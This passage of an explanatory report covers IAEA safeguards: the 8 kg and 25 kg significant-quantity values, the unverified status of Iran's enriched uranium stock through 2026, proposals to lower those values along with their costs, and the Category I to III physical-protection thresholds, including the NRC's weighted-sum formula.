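| Up to 60 percent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20 percent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 as HEU, 0.5 as LEU |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the uranium enriched up to 60 percent, or 10.4 SQs. The agency estimated the other 8 kg, about a fifth of an SQ, from Iran's information and the plants' past operating records. The material enriched up to 20 percent has two values in the table because it is on the boundary between HEU and LEU.

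HEU that has never been in a reactor falls under the one-month goal. Ynetnews' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* noted in November 2025 that the agency's guidelines call for monthly verification of such a stock. A year later inspectors had still not seen Iran's stock. In a report dated 13 November 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes the passage and adds that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium (the sum of the last three rows of the table) are also unknown.

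Inspectors can still work at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian news site's Persian version of the November report, says they visited in September and October, verified the plant's nuclear material and design, and prepared to check spent fuel that the operator expects to move to dry storage in 2027. The IAEA's June report described its visits to Bushehr as quarterly, which fits the three-month goal for irradiated fuel. The agency had no access to ten other declared facilities that the strikes of June 2025 had left untouched, including a research reactor in Tehran, so damage explains only part of the agency's lack of access. According to Tabnak, the agency kept notifying Iran of planned inspections, but Iran admitted inspectors only to Bushehr.

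The agency also has satellite images, which can show activity but not enrichment or quantity. Early in 2026 it saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. Grossi said in June that the "widespread impression" was that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. An impression cannot meet either part of an inspection goal. The agency also cannot say where at Isfahan Iran's newest enrichment plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

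The agency has still not accused Iran of diversion. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, and in November Iran again blamed American threats for the lack of normal safeguards. Four Western governments replied at the Board that no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters).

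On 17 June, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that left the fate of Iran's enriched uranium stock to a final agreement, with dilution inside Iran under IAEA supervision as one option. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. If Iran had diluted all its 60 percent uranium to just under 20 percent, the 265 kg of uranium-235 in it would have counted as about 3.5 SQs of LEU instead of 10.6 SQs of HEU, ignoring the small amount of uranium-235 in the diluting material. The timeliness goal would have lengthened from one month to one year. The uranium-235 would still have been in Iran, but Iran would have needed to enrich it again before using it in a weapon.

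If inspectors do return, they will have to establish the inventory again, because monitoring has been interrupted since their last measurements. One SQ is a little over 9 percent of the stock enriched to 60 percent. By the same calculation as for the reprocessing plant, a 95 percent chance of detecting that one SQ was missing would require inspectors to know the amount of uranium-235 with a standard deviation of no more than about 7.6 kg, or 3 percent. That should be easy if the storage cylinders are intact, since inspectors can weigh them and sample the contents. If the strikes broke some of them open, inspectors would have to estimate how much uranium had escaped or lay under rubble, and keeping the error to 3 percent could be hard.

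## Are 8 kg and 25 kg too high, and why have they not changed?

Both values are probably too high for a state with capable engineers. David Kyd, then the IAEA's spokesman, acknowledged in 1994 that the agency had known this for some time. The values have not changed mainly because lower ones would require more inspection work, which member states would have to pay for, and because some plants could not measure their material well enough to meet a lower standard.

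### The proposals

In August 1994 Cochran and Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, on behalf of the NRDC. They asked him to reduce the SQ to 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and to 3 kg for the uranium-235 in HEU, about an eighth of the existing values. Germany had recently seized nuclear material apparently smuggled out of Russia, and newspapers were making the seizures look minor by comparing them with the usual estimates of the amount needed for a bomb.

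Cochran and Paine argued that techniques known only to American designers around 1950 had since been published, so the IAEA should assume that any government could use them. They also pointed out that a weapon less powerful than the bombs of 1945 would need less material and could still devastate a city center. Because a state could take material from more than one plant, they wanted the SQ to be much smaller than the amount needed for a weapon. The IAEA has partly addressed this last concern by analyzing each country as a whole as well as its separate plants.

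Other specialists wanted a smaller reduction. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear weapons, told The New York Times that the plutonium value should fall at least to 4 kg and perhaps lower. William Quirk, a weapons expert at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, thought the exact number mattered less than starting a public discussion, and favored a lower value if it was economically feasible. The US Department of Energy had just reduced its estimate for a small weapon to 4 kg of plutonium, according to The Wall Street Journal, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked her experts to review the question.

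The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a research group in Washington, revived the case for lower values in 2021. *Grim Prospect* (Lisowski, 2021), a study for NPEC under a State Department contract, modeled the casualties from a low-yield nuclear weapon in five Middle Eastern cities. It found that such a weapon could cause as many casualties as the bombs of 1945 with much less material than one SQ. NPEC's director, Henry Sokolski, concluded in Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal* that the IAEA should cut its values by more than half and inspect at least twice as often.

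Woo, Lee and Ryu (2021), in *Reconsideration of Significant Quantity (SQ) for Pu*, also recommended a lower plutonium value, but for military reasons. They calculated that a more accurate weapon can destroy the same target with a smaller explosion, so they argued that weapons needing less plutonium have become more attractive. This argument fits established nuclear forces better than it fits a government making its first device, because that government may have no accurate missile to carry it.

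| Source of the figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 in HEU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, current value | 8 kg | 25 kg | A state's first device, with an allowance for losses |
| Garwin, 1994 | 4 kg or somewhat less | None given | The SQ should represent a hazardous amount |
| US Department of Energy | 4 kg | None given | Estimate for a small weapon |
| NRDC, 1994 and 1995 | 1 kg | 3 kg | Advanced techniques are widely available |
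| NPEC, 2021 | Less than 4 kg | Less than 12.5 kg | A weaker bomb can kill as many people |

The evidence for 4 kg of plutonium is better than that for 1 kg. Garwin and the Energy Department, who both had access to classified knowledge, arrived at similar figures. Cochran told The New York Times that he had relied on his own calculations, government documents and conversations with weapons experts who would not be named. The newspaper also found that many experts considered the old values dangerously out of date, even if the NRDC's were perhaps too strict.

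There are fewer estimates for uranium, because Garwin and the department gave figures only for plutonium. Lisowski's estimates of the material needed have the same upper and lower limits as Cochran and Paine's, so the two sets are probably not independent. Her own contribution was the casualty modeling.

### Skilled designers and beginners

Carson Mark, who led weapons design at Los Alamos from 1950 to 1970, accepted that sophisticated designers could build a weapon with less material. He objected that terrorists might not be able to, and called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". Ted Taylor, another former Los Alamos designer, praised the NRDC for publishing the lower figures.

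Mark's objection matters more for guards than for inspectors. The SQ concerns governments, which have more money, time and trained staff than a terrorist group. Some governments might still need a beginner's amount of material for a first weapon, but others would not.

Cochran and Paine answered the point about skill by naming Japan, Germany, Israel, India and Pakistan as countries with highly developed nuclear industries. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so comprehensive safeguards don't apply to them. Japan and Germany are better examples because both have accepted inspections on all their nuclear material. An SQ that suits a country with few physicists will be too high for Japan and Germany.

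The IAEA uses the same value for every country, so it cannot be right for all of them. If the value is too low for a country, inspectors do some unnecessary work there, but if it is too high, they may miss the loss of enough material for a weapon. The second mistake is worse, which is a good reason to set the value with the most capable states in mind. The agency could instead set lower values for advanced countries only, but several governments have already objected to differences in how inspectors treat states.

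The allowance for losses explains little of the gap between the official values and the proposed ones. For the current SQ of 8 kg of plutonium to be right, a state would have to lose half its material in processing if a weapon took 4 kg, and seven-eighths if it took 1 kg. Cochran and Paine called it imprudent to raise the SQ for losses at all, since much of the scrap is recoverable. They may be too strict about a first weapon, because a government trying to finish before the next inspection might not take the time to recover scrap. But this could justify only a modest allowance.

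As Moore notes, the Energy Department assumes a different adversary from the IAEA's, so its 4 kg figure is not simply a correction of the IAEA's value. But The Wall Street Journal described the 4 kg figure as an estimate of the plutonium a small weapon requires, which is relevant whether a thief or a government holds the plutonium.

### Materials that may be controlled too tightly

Lowering every value would also mean more work on material that few states would choose for a weapon. In a 2016 article in *The Nonproliferation Review* that Moore cites, Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the SQs of different materials with the categories that national regulators use. They found that the current values could leave some materials under-regulated while imposing disproportionately tight accounting on others. They suggested changes that might make safeguards more effective and cheaper, though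 they acknowledged drawbacks.

National rules and the IAEA's SQs imply different relative dangers for plutonium and uranium. The strictest category of physical protection starts at 2 kg for plutonium and 5 kg for the uranium-235 in HEU, so 1 kg of plutonium counts the same as 2.5 kg of uranium-235. Under the IAEA's SQs, it counts the same as a little over 3 kg. Under the NRDC's proposal, it would count the same as 3 kg, which is close to the IAEA's ratio, so the proposal would tighten the whole system while barely changing how the two materials compare.

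*The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*, an Australian government paper, also recommends strict standards for material that poses a significant proliferation risk and more flexible ones for lower-risk material. Its argument is about the material's form and composition, which a single mass for each element largely does not reflect.

Sorting materials more finely would let the IAEA check the dangerous ones more closely by spending less time on the rest. It would also give governments more to argue about, because every owner of a particular fuel would have a reason to want it in a lenient class. At present, 8 kg applies to nearly all plutonium, so nobody has to negotiate how to classify a batch.

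### The IAEA's reply

Bruno Pellaud, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department, answered the NRDC on Blix's behalf on 13 September 1994. He agreed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old, but wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly. He said that each time it had considered the mass of material, its isotopes, the availability of weapons technology and the costs of safeguards, and found "not sufficient justification" for a change.

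Pellaud gave no dates or results for these reviews, so readers can't check them from his letter. The reviews considered costs, but the amount of material a weapon takes does not depend on the IAEA's budget. If reviewers counted the expense of inspections against a lower SQ, they might have kept the value even while believing it was too high for some states.

His second argument, a statistical one, was that assurance depends on the SQ, the probability of detection and the timeliness of inspections together. Inspectors have some chance of detecting a loss of any size, and that chance rises gradually with the amount missing, so they are almost as likely to detect a loss of 7.9 kg as one of 8 kg.

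Two simple cases show the extent of this effect. The first is the store of 200 two-kilogram cans described earlier, where inspectors measure 106 of them. The second is a bulk plant whose measurements are just precise enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Plutonium missing | Chance of detection at the store | Chance of detection at the bulk plant |
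|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 95 percent | 95 percent |
| 4 kg | 78 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 kg | 53 percent | 21 percent |
| 1 kg | Depends on how precisely inspectors measure each can | 11 percent |

Pellaud was right about the continuum, and it offers real protection at the store, where a government that took 4 kg would still run a 78 percent risk of discovery. Protection is weaker at the bulk plant. A loss of 1 kg there, enough for a weapon if Cochran and Paine's figure is right, would set off an alarm only 11 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in a year when nothing is missing. Large reprocessing plants are worse still, since their material balances cannot reliably reveal a loss of even 8 kg.

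The agency gave a similar answer in 2021. Its head of media, Fredrik Dahl, told Al Jazeera that safeguards under a comprehensive agreement, and under an Additional Protocol where one applies, enable the agency to detect in time the diversion of less than one SQ. Sokolski replied that Iran had not joined the protocol. Dahl gave no probabilities, so his statement is compatible with both columns of the table. Seals, cameras and environmental samples probably improve detection over the accounts alone, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

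The IAEA could also tighten its checks without changing the SQ, by raising its target for the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. If the SQ were 4 kg, inspectors at the store would need to sample 156 cans, and that sample would also give them a 99.8 percent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. Raising the target for 8 kg to 99.8 percent would therefore require exactly the same work as halving the SQ. Governments might find the higher target easier to accept, since nobody would have to declare that the old SQ was wrong. However, the public would have trouble noticing the change, because the agency keeps its detection targets for individual countries confidential.

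Sokolski (2025), in *IAEA Inspections and Safeguards*, proposes that the agency also tolerate more false alarms. If it accepted a false alarm rate of 20 percent instead of 5 percent, the smallest loss detectable from the bulk plant's accounts with 95 percent probability would fall from 8 kg to about 6 kg. With one test a year, the operator would then face a needless investigation every five years on average instead of every twenty.

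### Would halving the SQ double the inspections?

Under the IAEA's rules, the SQ governs the scope of the checks, as the American think tank FDD (2017) notes, but the timing of visits depends on the conversion time. A store of separated plutonium falls under the one-month goal whether one SQ is 8 kg or 4 kg. Moore is therefore not quite right that reducing the plutonium SQ from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often, and neither is Lisowski, who also writes that the SQ determines how often inspectors visit.

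Inspection frequency can also change without a change in the SQ. Sokolski reports that the Additional Protocol can reduce routine inspections at an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one. The SQ for the plutonium in the reactor's spent fuel remains 8 kg.

The IAEA detects gradual losses mainly through the annual balance and uses the visits in between to detect sudden removals. A sudden removal of 4 kg takes no less time to notice than one of 8 kg. Moore's claim would hold if inspectors relied on each visit to catch a slow, steady loss, because such a loss reaches 4 kg in half the time it takes to reach 8 kg.

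A lower SQ could still lead to more visits in two ways. Inspectors would have to pay more attention to small stocks, as Cochran and Paine pointed out, because a state might combine several of them. A laboratory with 5 kg of separated plutonium has less than one SQ today but would have more than one if the SQ were 4 kg. Cochran noted in 2005 that much lower SQs could also significantly affect the estimated conversion times, presumably because a state would have less metal to process. Even so, the agency would not necessarily shorten the one-month goal, which is already longer than its conversion time for plutonium metal.

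The work on each visit would certainly grow. How much it grows at the store depends on the chance of detection the IAEA wants.

| SQ for plutonium | Cans to measure for a 50 percent chance | Cans to measure for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 32 | 106 |
| 4 kg | 59 | 156 |

If the SQ were halved, inspectors would have to measure 84 percent more cans to reach a 50 percent chance of detection and 47 percent more to reach 95 percent. At a bulk plant, the permitted measurement error would fall by half, so the operator might have to buy new instruments or stop the plant more often to clean it out.

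Halving the SQ would not necessarily double the frequency of inspections, but it might still double the cost. Governments deciding whether to support a lower SQ would probably care more about the cost than about the number of visits.

### An alarm in the first year instead of the fifth

Cochran and Paine used a small plutonium fuel plant to show what a lower SQ would mean. The plant processes about 700 kg of plutonium a year. Each year the finished fuel contains about 15 kg less plutonium than went in, and the operator says the difference is still inside the sealed equipment. Instruments outside the equipment can confirm this only to within about 10 percent.

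After one year the uncertainty is 10 percent of 15 kg, or 1.5 kg. It grows by 1.5 kg each year as more plutonium collects, reaching 7.5 kg after five years, close to the present SQ of 8 kg. In Cochran and Paine's account, the IAEA would become seriously concerned only then. With an SQ of 1 kg, the uncertainty would exceed that amount within the first year, and the agency would have to ask the operator four years earlier to shut down, clean out the equipment and weigh what was there.

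The example resembled a real problem, the plutonium missing from a processing facility in Japan, which the Wall Street Journal mentioned in its report on the NRDC's proposal. Cochran and Paine also thought their simplified plant was too favorable to the operator, because it leaves out the errors in measuring what enters the plant and what leaves in the fuel rods.

Part of the five-year delay comes from the test used in the example rather than from the SQ. Under that test, a clean-out is required only when the uncertainty equals a full SQ. The agency's original standard, a 95 percent chance of detection with 5 percent false alarms, is stricter because it requires the standard deviation to stay below about 30 percent of an SQ. If the 10 percent in the example is a standard deviation, that standard would require a clean-out during the second year, even with the present SQ.

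| SQ for plutonium | Time until the uncertainty equals one SQ | Time until the plant fails the 95 and 5 percent standard |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 5 years and 4 months | 19 months |
| 4 kg | 2 years and 8 months | 10 months |
| 1 kg | 8 months | 10 weeks |

By the stricter standard, the IAEA could have made inspections at this plant much more sensitive in 1994 by insisting on its existing values. The last row also shows why operators opposed the NRDC. A plant that had to stop and empty its equipment every ten weeks would have difficulty making fuel unless someone invented much better instruments.

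Cochran and Paine suspected that this was one reason the official value survived. They wrote that the IAEA's motives for keeping it ranged from a shortage of money to the inability of certain plants to meet even the current standard. If the agency lowered the SQ, more of its inspection results would fall short. According to FDD, under the evaluation in use around 2000, the agency recorded the quantity component as not attained if any one of a core set of checks was left incomplete. The agency also gave that component more weight than timeliness when it drew its conclusions.

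Whether that would be embarrassing depends on what the goals are for. The nuclear analyst Marvin Miller considered it reasonable to treat them as performance criteria, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a later paper that revisits his work. He thought this would protect the credibility of safeguards and push governments to keep accounts strict enough to deter theft by insiders. But the IAEA treats the goals as guidelines, which makes it easier to accept that a plant can't meet them. The paper adds that the agency no longer applies the goals universally.

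### Who would pay

The IAEA was spending 68 million dollars a year on inspections in 1994, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries. Kyd told The Wall Street Journal that this spending could easily double if the agency had to account for cumulative losses at lower levels. Its 121 member states preferred the higher values partly because of that cost. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said.

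His estimate was a round figure given to a reporter with no accompanying calculation. The budget later more than doubled without any change in the SQ. Sokolski puts spending on nuclear verification at about $70 million in 1984, $150 million in 2004 and $160 million in 2019, not adjusted for inflation. By his count, the plutonium and HEU under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes to 120 tonnes and then to 420 tonnes over the same period. The amount of material per million dollars was therefore about nine times as large in 2019 as in 1984.

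Tonnes are a crude measure of inspection work, since inspecting a large sealed store may take less effort than inspecting a small plant full of pipes. Inspection methods have also improved. *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (2022), from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, attributes significant savings to computers and better equipment. Kyd's estimate of a doubling might now be too high because each measurement costs less, or too low because there is much more to measure.

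Operators would also face costs. Marilyn Meigs of BNFL Inc., the American subsidiary of the company that reprocessed Britain's spent fuel, told The New York Times in 1994 that the NRDC's plan would force companies to fit new instruments in factories, trucks, planes and trains. She said this would be so expensive that nobody would do it. She accused the NRDC of using safeguards as a pretext to try to shut down reprocessing.

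Cochran openly disliked the industry. He replied that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce, and that as long as countries used it, they should have adequate safeguards for it. His motives don't affect the physics, but they help explain why the proposal made so little progress. Japan, Russia and several European countries had recently invested heavily in plutonium fuel, and a technical correction to the SQ could have put much of that investment at risk.

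Meigs also said that nobody had ever diverted material from a site under safeguards. This is limited evidence, since the system might miss small losses. Her suggestion that governments concentrate on getting "renegade nations" to accept the existing safeguards was better, because a lower SQ would not have revealed Iraq's secret plants. Pellaud told the NRDC that the agency was studying changes to the SQ and its other parameters, together with new measures to find undeclared activities. He said it would present a strengthened and more cost-effective system to its Board in March 1995. The work led to the Additional Protocol, but the SQ stayed the same.

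New plants might avoid some of the expense. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* describes safeguards by design, in which the builder plans for inspection from the start and so reduces the risk of the costly refitting that Meigs complained about. The IAEA could in principle adopt a lower SQ for new plants and let old ones keep the present value until they close, although inspectors would then apply two standards to the same plutonium.

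Sokolski suggests that the owners of the plants that are hardest to inspect should pay more toward the cost. He would have user fees replace the present system, in which member states contribute according to a UN formula. This would answer Kyd's objection about money but not the one about resistance. In 2021 Sokolski himself expected opposition from states that already "chafe" at the number of inspections they receive.

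He also doubts that a lower SQ could fix safeguards on plutonium fuel. NPEC considers timely detection impossible for separated plutonium and HEU, and a smaller SQ would give diplomats no more time to respond. Sokolski therefore wants the IAEA to distinguish material it can safeguard from material it can only monitor. He recommends physical security similar to that at military sites for plants and stocks that the IAEA can only monitor.

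### The position in 2026

The IAEA does not appear to have announced a review of the SQ values in 2026, and it still uses them in its most prominent case, Iran. Its 27 February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), bases the detection goal for Iran's HEU on one SQ.

Under the NRDC's values, the uranium enriched to 60 percent would count as 88 SQs instead of between 10 and 11. Newspapers that treat an SQ as a bomb would report eight times as many bombs. For a 95 percent chance of detecting that one SQ was missing, returning inspectors would need to know the amount of uranium-235 to within about 0.3 percent instead of 3 percent.

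The IAEA finds it no easier to raise money now than in Kyd's day. Its document on raising resources, *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026), lists a growing safeguards workload and continuing budget constraints among the agency's challenges. Moore, writing a month earlier, called the agency chronically underfunded and the SQ a politically charged subject for its members. He did not propose a new number, but wrote that if a state could divert enough material for a weapon without detection under the present values, governments should recognize the "hole", keep evaluating it and change the values if the risk becomes too great.

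## How do Categories I to III decide how material must be guarded?

A regulator uses a table to determine how heavily an operator must guard its nuclear material. The table assigns a category based on the element, the enrichment if it is uranium, whether the material has been in a reactor, and the quantity. A store with 1.9 kg of separated plutonium is in Category II, and another 100 g would put it in Category I. The operator would then need an extra layer of barriers, and guards in close contact with a response force.

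### The category table

The current table is in INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, the IAEA's 2011 recommendations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear plants, copied it into its export rules as *Appendix M to Part 110*.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium | From 2 kg | Above 500 g and below 2 kg | Above 15 g, up to 500 g |
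| Unirradiated uranium-233 | From 2 kg | Above 500 g and below 2 kg | Above 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated HEU | From 5 kg | Above 1 kg and below 5 kg | Above 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched to at least 10 but less than 20 percent | None | From 10 kg | Above 1 kg and below 10 kg |
| Uranium-235 in unirradiated uranium enriched above natural but below 10 percent | None | None | From 10 kg |
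| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium or low-enriched fuel (less than 10 percent fissile) | None | All such fuel | None |

As with the SQ, the uranium figures count only the uranium-235. Category I therefore begins at 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, or about 5.6 kg enriched to 90 percent. Reactor fuel enriched to 5 percent enters Category III at 200 kg of uranium and stays there no matter how much the operator has.

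Reaching 20 percent enrichment can move uranium up two categories. For example, 6 kg of uranium-235 is in Category III if the uranium is enriched to 19 percent, but in Category I if it is enriched to 20 percent.

The table excludes natural uranium, depleted uranium, thorium and amounts too small for Category III, for which the IAEA recommends only "prudent management practice." It also excludes plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, much as the SQ does.

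"Unirradiated" here includes material that has been in a reactor if its radiation, measured one meter away without shielding, is no more than 1 gray per hour (the gray is a unit of absorbed radiation dose). Spent fuel can therefore count as unirradiated once it has decayed enough. Fuel that was in Category I or II when fresh may drop one category while its radiation is above that level, because the radiation makes it harder to steal.

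This allowance dates from 1977 and is based on the assumption that thieves care about their own survival. The draft of Revision 5 that Everton and colleagues described in 2010 warned states to think carefully before using it if they expected attackers "willing to die to accomplish their mission". A plant that lost the allowance might have to rebuild much of its security.

The row for irradiated fuel reflects the needs of international transport, so a state may choose another category for spent fuel within its borders. Canada categorizes spent fuel by plutonium content in its *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2025). Irradiated low-enriched or natural uranium fuel is in Category II if it contains more than 500 g of plutonium, and in Category III if it contains between 15 and 500 g. At about 1 percent plutonium, 50 kg of ordinary spent fuel would contain 500 g.

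### What each category adds

Annex I of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material sets out basic duties for each category during international transport and any storage on the way. American regulations repeat the annex word for word in *Appendix E to Part 73*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The IAEA's recommendations extend the same sequence to plants, with one secure area inside another. The table combines the annex and the recommendations.

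| Category | Storage and use | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| III | A limited access area, where the operator controls who enters | Sender, carrier and receiver agree in advance when, where and how responsibility for the material will pass between them |
| II | Adds a protected area, with a physical barrier, a small number of controlled entrances, and constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices | The same as Category III |
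| I | Adds an inner area inside the protected area, entry only for people whose trustworthiness the operator has checked (or people they escort), and guards in close communication with response forces | Adds escorts who watch the shipment constantly and stay in close communication with response forces |

Annex I sets different storage rules for Categories II and III but the same transport rules. Transport protection increases substantially at Category I, which adds escorts. The annex's one rule for material outside the categories requires anyone shipping more than 500 kg of natural uranium, other than as ore or ore residue, to announce the shipment in advance and confirm its arrival.

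The limited access area was new in Revision 5. Everton and colleagues expected it to cost most operators little, since an ordinary site fence would often be enough. The inner area is much older. In its 1989 recommendations, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, the IAEA already said that operators should use and store Category I material only in an inner area and let in as few people as possible. It also said that everyone in the surrounding protected area should carry a pass or badge.

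Guards and barriers depend on each other. A fence only delays an intruder, so it helps little unless someone notices the intruder and a response force arrives before they leave. Extra layers give the force more time, but an operator can't tell from a site plan whether that time is enough. Revision 5 puts more emphasis on testing the whole system, for example through mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, at Category I sites.

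Employees are harder to stop because they have a reason to be inside. Kikuchi (2017), a Japanese safeguards specialist, describes the usual precautions in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* as background checks and a two-person rule, under which colleagues watch each other in the most sensitive areas. Kikuchi considers these inadequate on their own because terrorists could coerce a trusted employee by taking their family hostage.

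He recommends adding frequent measurements, so that the operator notices a series of small thefts while it is still going on. Measurements can also reveal losses other than theft. At THORP, a British reprocessing plant, staff found a leak of plutonium solution by following discrepancies in the accounts. But frequent measurement has the same limits here as in safeguards.

The category sets a minimum level of protection, and the expected attacker determines how strong that protection must be. Since 1999 the IAEA has recommended that states write a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a security system must be able to defeat. Two countries can therefore assign different numbers of guards to identical Category I stores. For less sensitive material, Revision 5 lets a state rely on a more general threat assessment, which takes less work.

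The categories were designed to guard against theft and work poorly for sabotage. A power reactor may have only Category III fresh fuel and Category II spent fuel, yet an attack on its cooling systems could spread radioactive material over a large area. The IAEA advised states in 1989 to protect such plants adequately, whatever category their material is in. Operators do this by designating vital areas around the equipment whose failure could endanger the public.

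### What binds states and what is advice

The recommendations are older than the convention. A panel of experts convened by the IAEA's director general prepared the first version in 1972. A second group revised it, and the agency published the result in 1975 as INFCIRC/225. Revision 1 followed in 1977 and contained a category table, which the convention's own table drew on.

The convention opened for signature on 3 March 1980, with the table in its Annex II. An official text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1987), the East German law gazette, shows that Category I already began at 2 kg of plutonium. The IAEA used the same figure in 1989 and 2011. Around 1989, several governments asked for a review of the table, but the thresholds for plutonium and HEU in Categories I and II did not change.

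Other parts of the table changed. In 1989 the IAEA gave irradiated fuel the category it had when fresh, which put most spent fuel from power reactors in Category III. The convention puts it in Category II, as Revision 5 now does. The 1989 table also exempted anything below a "radiologically significant quantity" instead of setting a lower limit of 15 g. A third revision in 1993 probably made both changes, as it was meant partly to bring the recommendations into line with the convention.

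The table and the duties in Annex I are binding on parties to the convention during international transport. The parties must also make the theft of nuclear material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material. These obligations concern material in peaceful use. The recommendations have sometimes had a wider scope. The 1977 version, for example, covered theft of material "whether peaceful or military", according to the IAEA's page for *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

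The amendment in force since 2016 binds only the states that have joined it. These states must apply twelve fundamental principles, as far as is reasonable and practicable, when protecting their domestic material and plants. One principle, the graded approach, says that protection should reflect the threat, the nature of the material, how attractive it is to a thief and how much harm its theft or sabotage could do.

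Details such as the need for an inner area in a domestic store with 2 kg of plutonium come from INFCIRC/225, not the amendment. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a set of workshop slides on Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225, presents the categories as a way to apply the graded approach. A state could therefore draw up a different table for its own plants and still argue that it was meeting the amendment, but it would have to use the convention's table when it shipped material abroad.

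UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds every state, including those outside the convention. It requires appropriate and effective physical protection but contains no categories.

The IAEA said in 1989 that its recommendations "are not mandatory upon a State". They become binding when governments write them into supply agreements or national law. Canada wrote them into law with its 2025 regulations, so Canadian operators must follow thresholds that are only advice internationally.

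### Combining uranium and plutonium

The IAEA's table has a separate row for each material, which leaves a gap when an operator has several. A site could keep just under 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, just under 2 kg of plutonium and just under 2 kg of uranium-233, and each material would still fall in Category II.

American law closes the gap with a weighted sum. In *Safeguard Categories of SNM*, the NRC explains how it adds up special nuclear material (SNM), the American term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. For Category I the sum is

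grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

where the uranium-235 counts only if it is in HEU. A total of 5,000 g or more is called a formula quantity and puts the holding in Category I.

Suppose a laboratory has 4,000 g of uranium-235 in HEU and 500 g of plutonium. Taken separately, the uranium is in Category II and the plutonium is in Category III. But the plutonium counts as 2.5 × 500 = 1,250 g, so the total is 5,250 g and the laboratory must protect the whole holding as Category I. With 400 g of plutonium, the holding would still have been in Category I. The site in the earlier example, with just under the limit for each of the three materials, would have a total of almost 15,000 g, or three formula quantities.

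If the laboratory's uranium were enriched to 19 percent, none of it would count toward the sum. The 500 g of plutonium would count as 1,250 g, far below a formula quantity, and the laboratory would have two Category III holdings instead of one Category I holding.

The weight given to plutonium and uranium-233 changes from one category to the next.

| Category | Weighted sum | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
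| I | Uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium) | 5,000 g or more |
| II | Uranium-235 + 2 × (uranium-233 + plutonium) | More than 1,000 g |
| III | Uranium-235 + uranium-233 + plutonium | 15 g |

Each weight is the ratio of the uranium-235 threshold to the plutonium threshold. Category I begins at 5,000 g of uranium-235 or 2,000 g of plutonium, a ratio of 2.5. For Category II the ratio is 1,000 to 500, or 2, and for Category III it is 15 to 15, or 1. The formula prevents a holding from staying below a threshold only because it is split between the two materials. Because the weights come from the existing thresholds, it adds no new judgment about how dangerous plutonium is compared with uranium.

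Regulators also have to decide which stores to add together. The Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, explains in an industry guide that the category depends on the total at a site because a terrorist group's main difficulty is getting enough fissile material. Canada adds up all the material of one kind at a facility but, among other exceptions, treats quantities more than 1,000 meters apart as separate. Two stores with 1.5 kg of plutonium each would together be in Category I if they were 400 meters apart, but each would be in Category II if they were 1,200 meters apart.

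The distance rule makes sense if thieves can reach only one of two stores before guards respond, but less so if the thief is an employee with access to both. It also lets an operator avoid the cost of Category I by spreading out its plutonium, which may or may not make the plutonium safer. The IAEA allowed a similar choice in 1989, when it accepted that a state might protect part of a facility at a different level from the rest.

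### Why 2 kg for guards and 8 kg for inspectors?

Category I begins at a quarter of an SQ for plutonium and uranium-233 and at a fifth of an SQ for HEU. A terrorist group would probably have less skill than a government and so need more plutonium, as Carson Mark argued when he opposed a lower SQ. It is therefore almost certainly wrong to explain the lower Category I thresholds by supposing that a thief could make a weapon with less material than a government could.

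Kikuchi quotes an early American policy statement that compared national controls with international ones. According to the statement, the managers and staff of a nuclear plant could be presumed to follow their own government's policy, so any diversion inside the country would probably be "on a small scale" and the work of one person or a few. A government that diverts its own material, by contrast, can use the whole plant.

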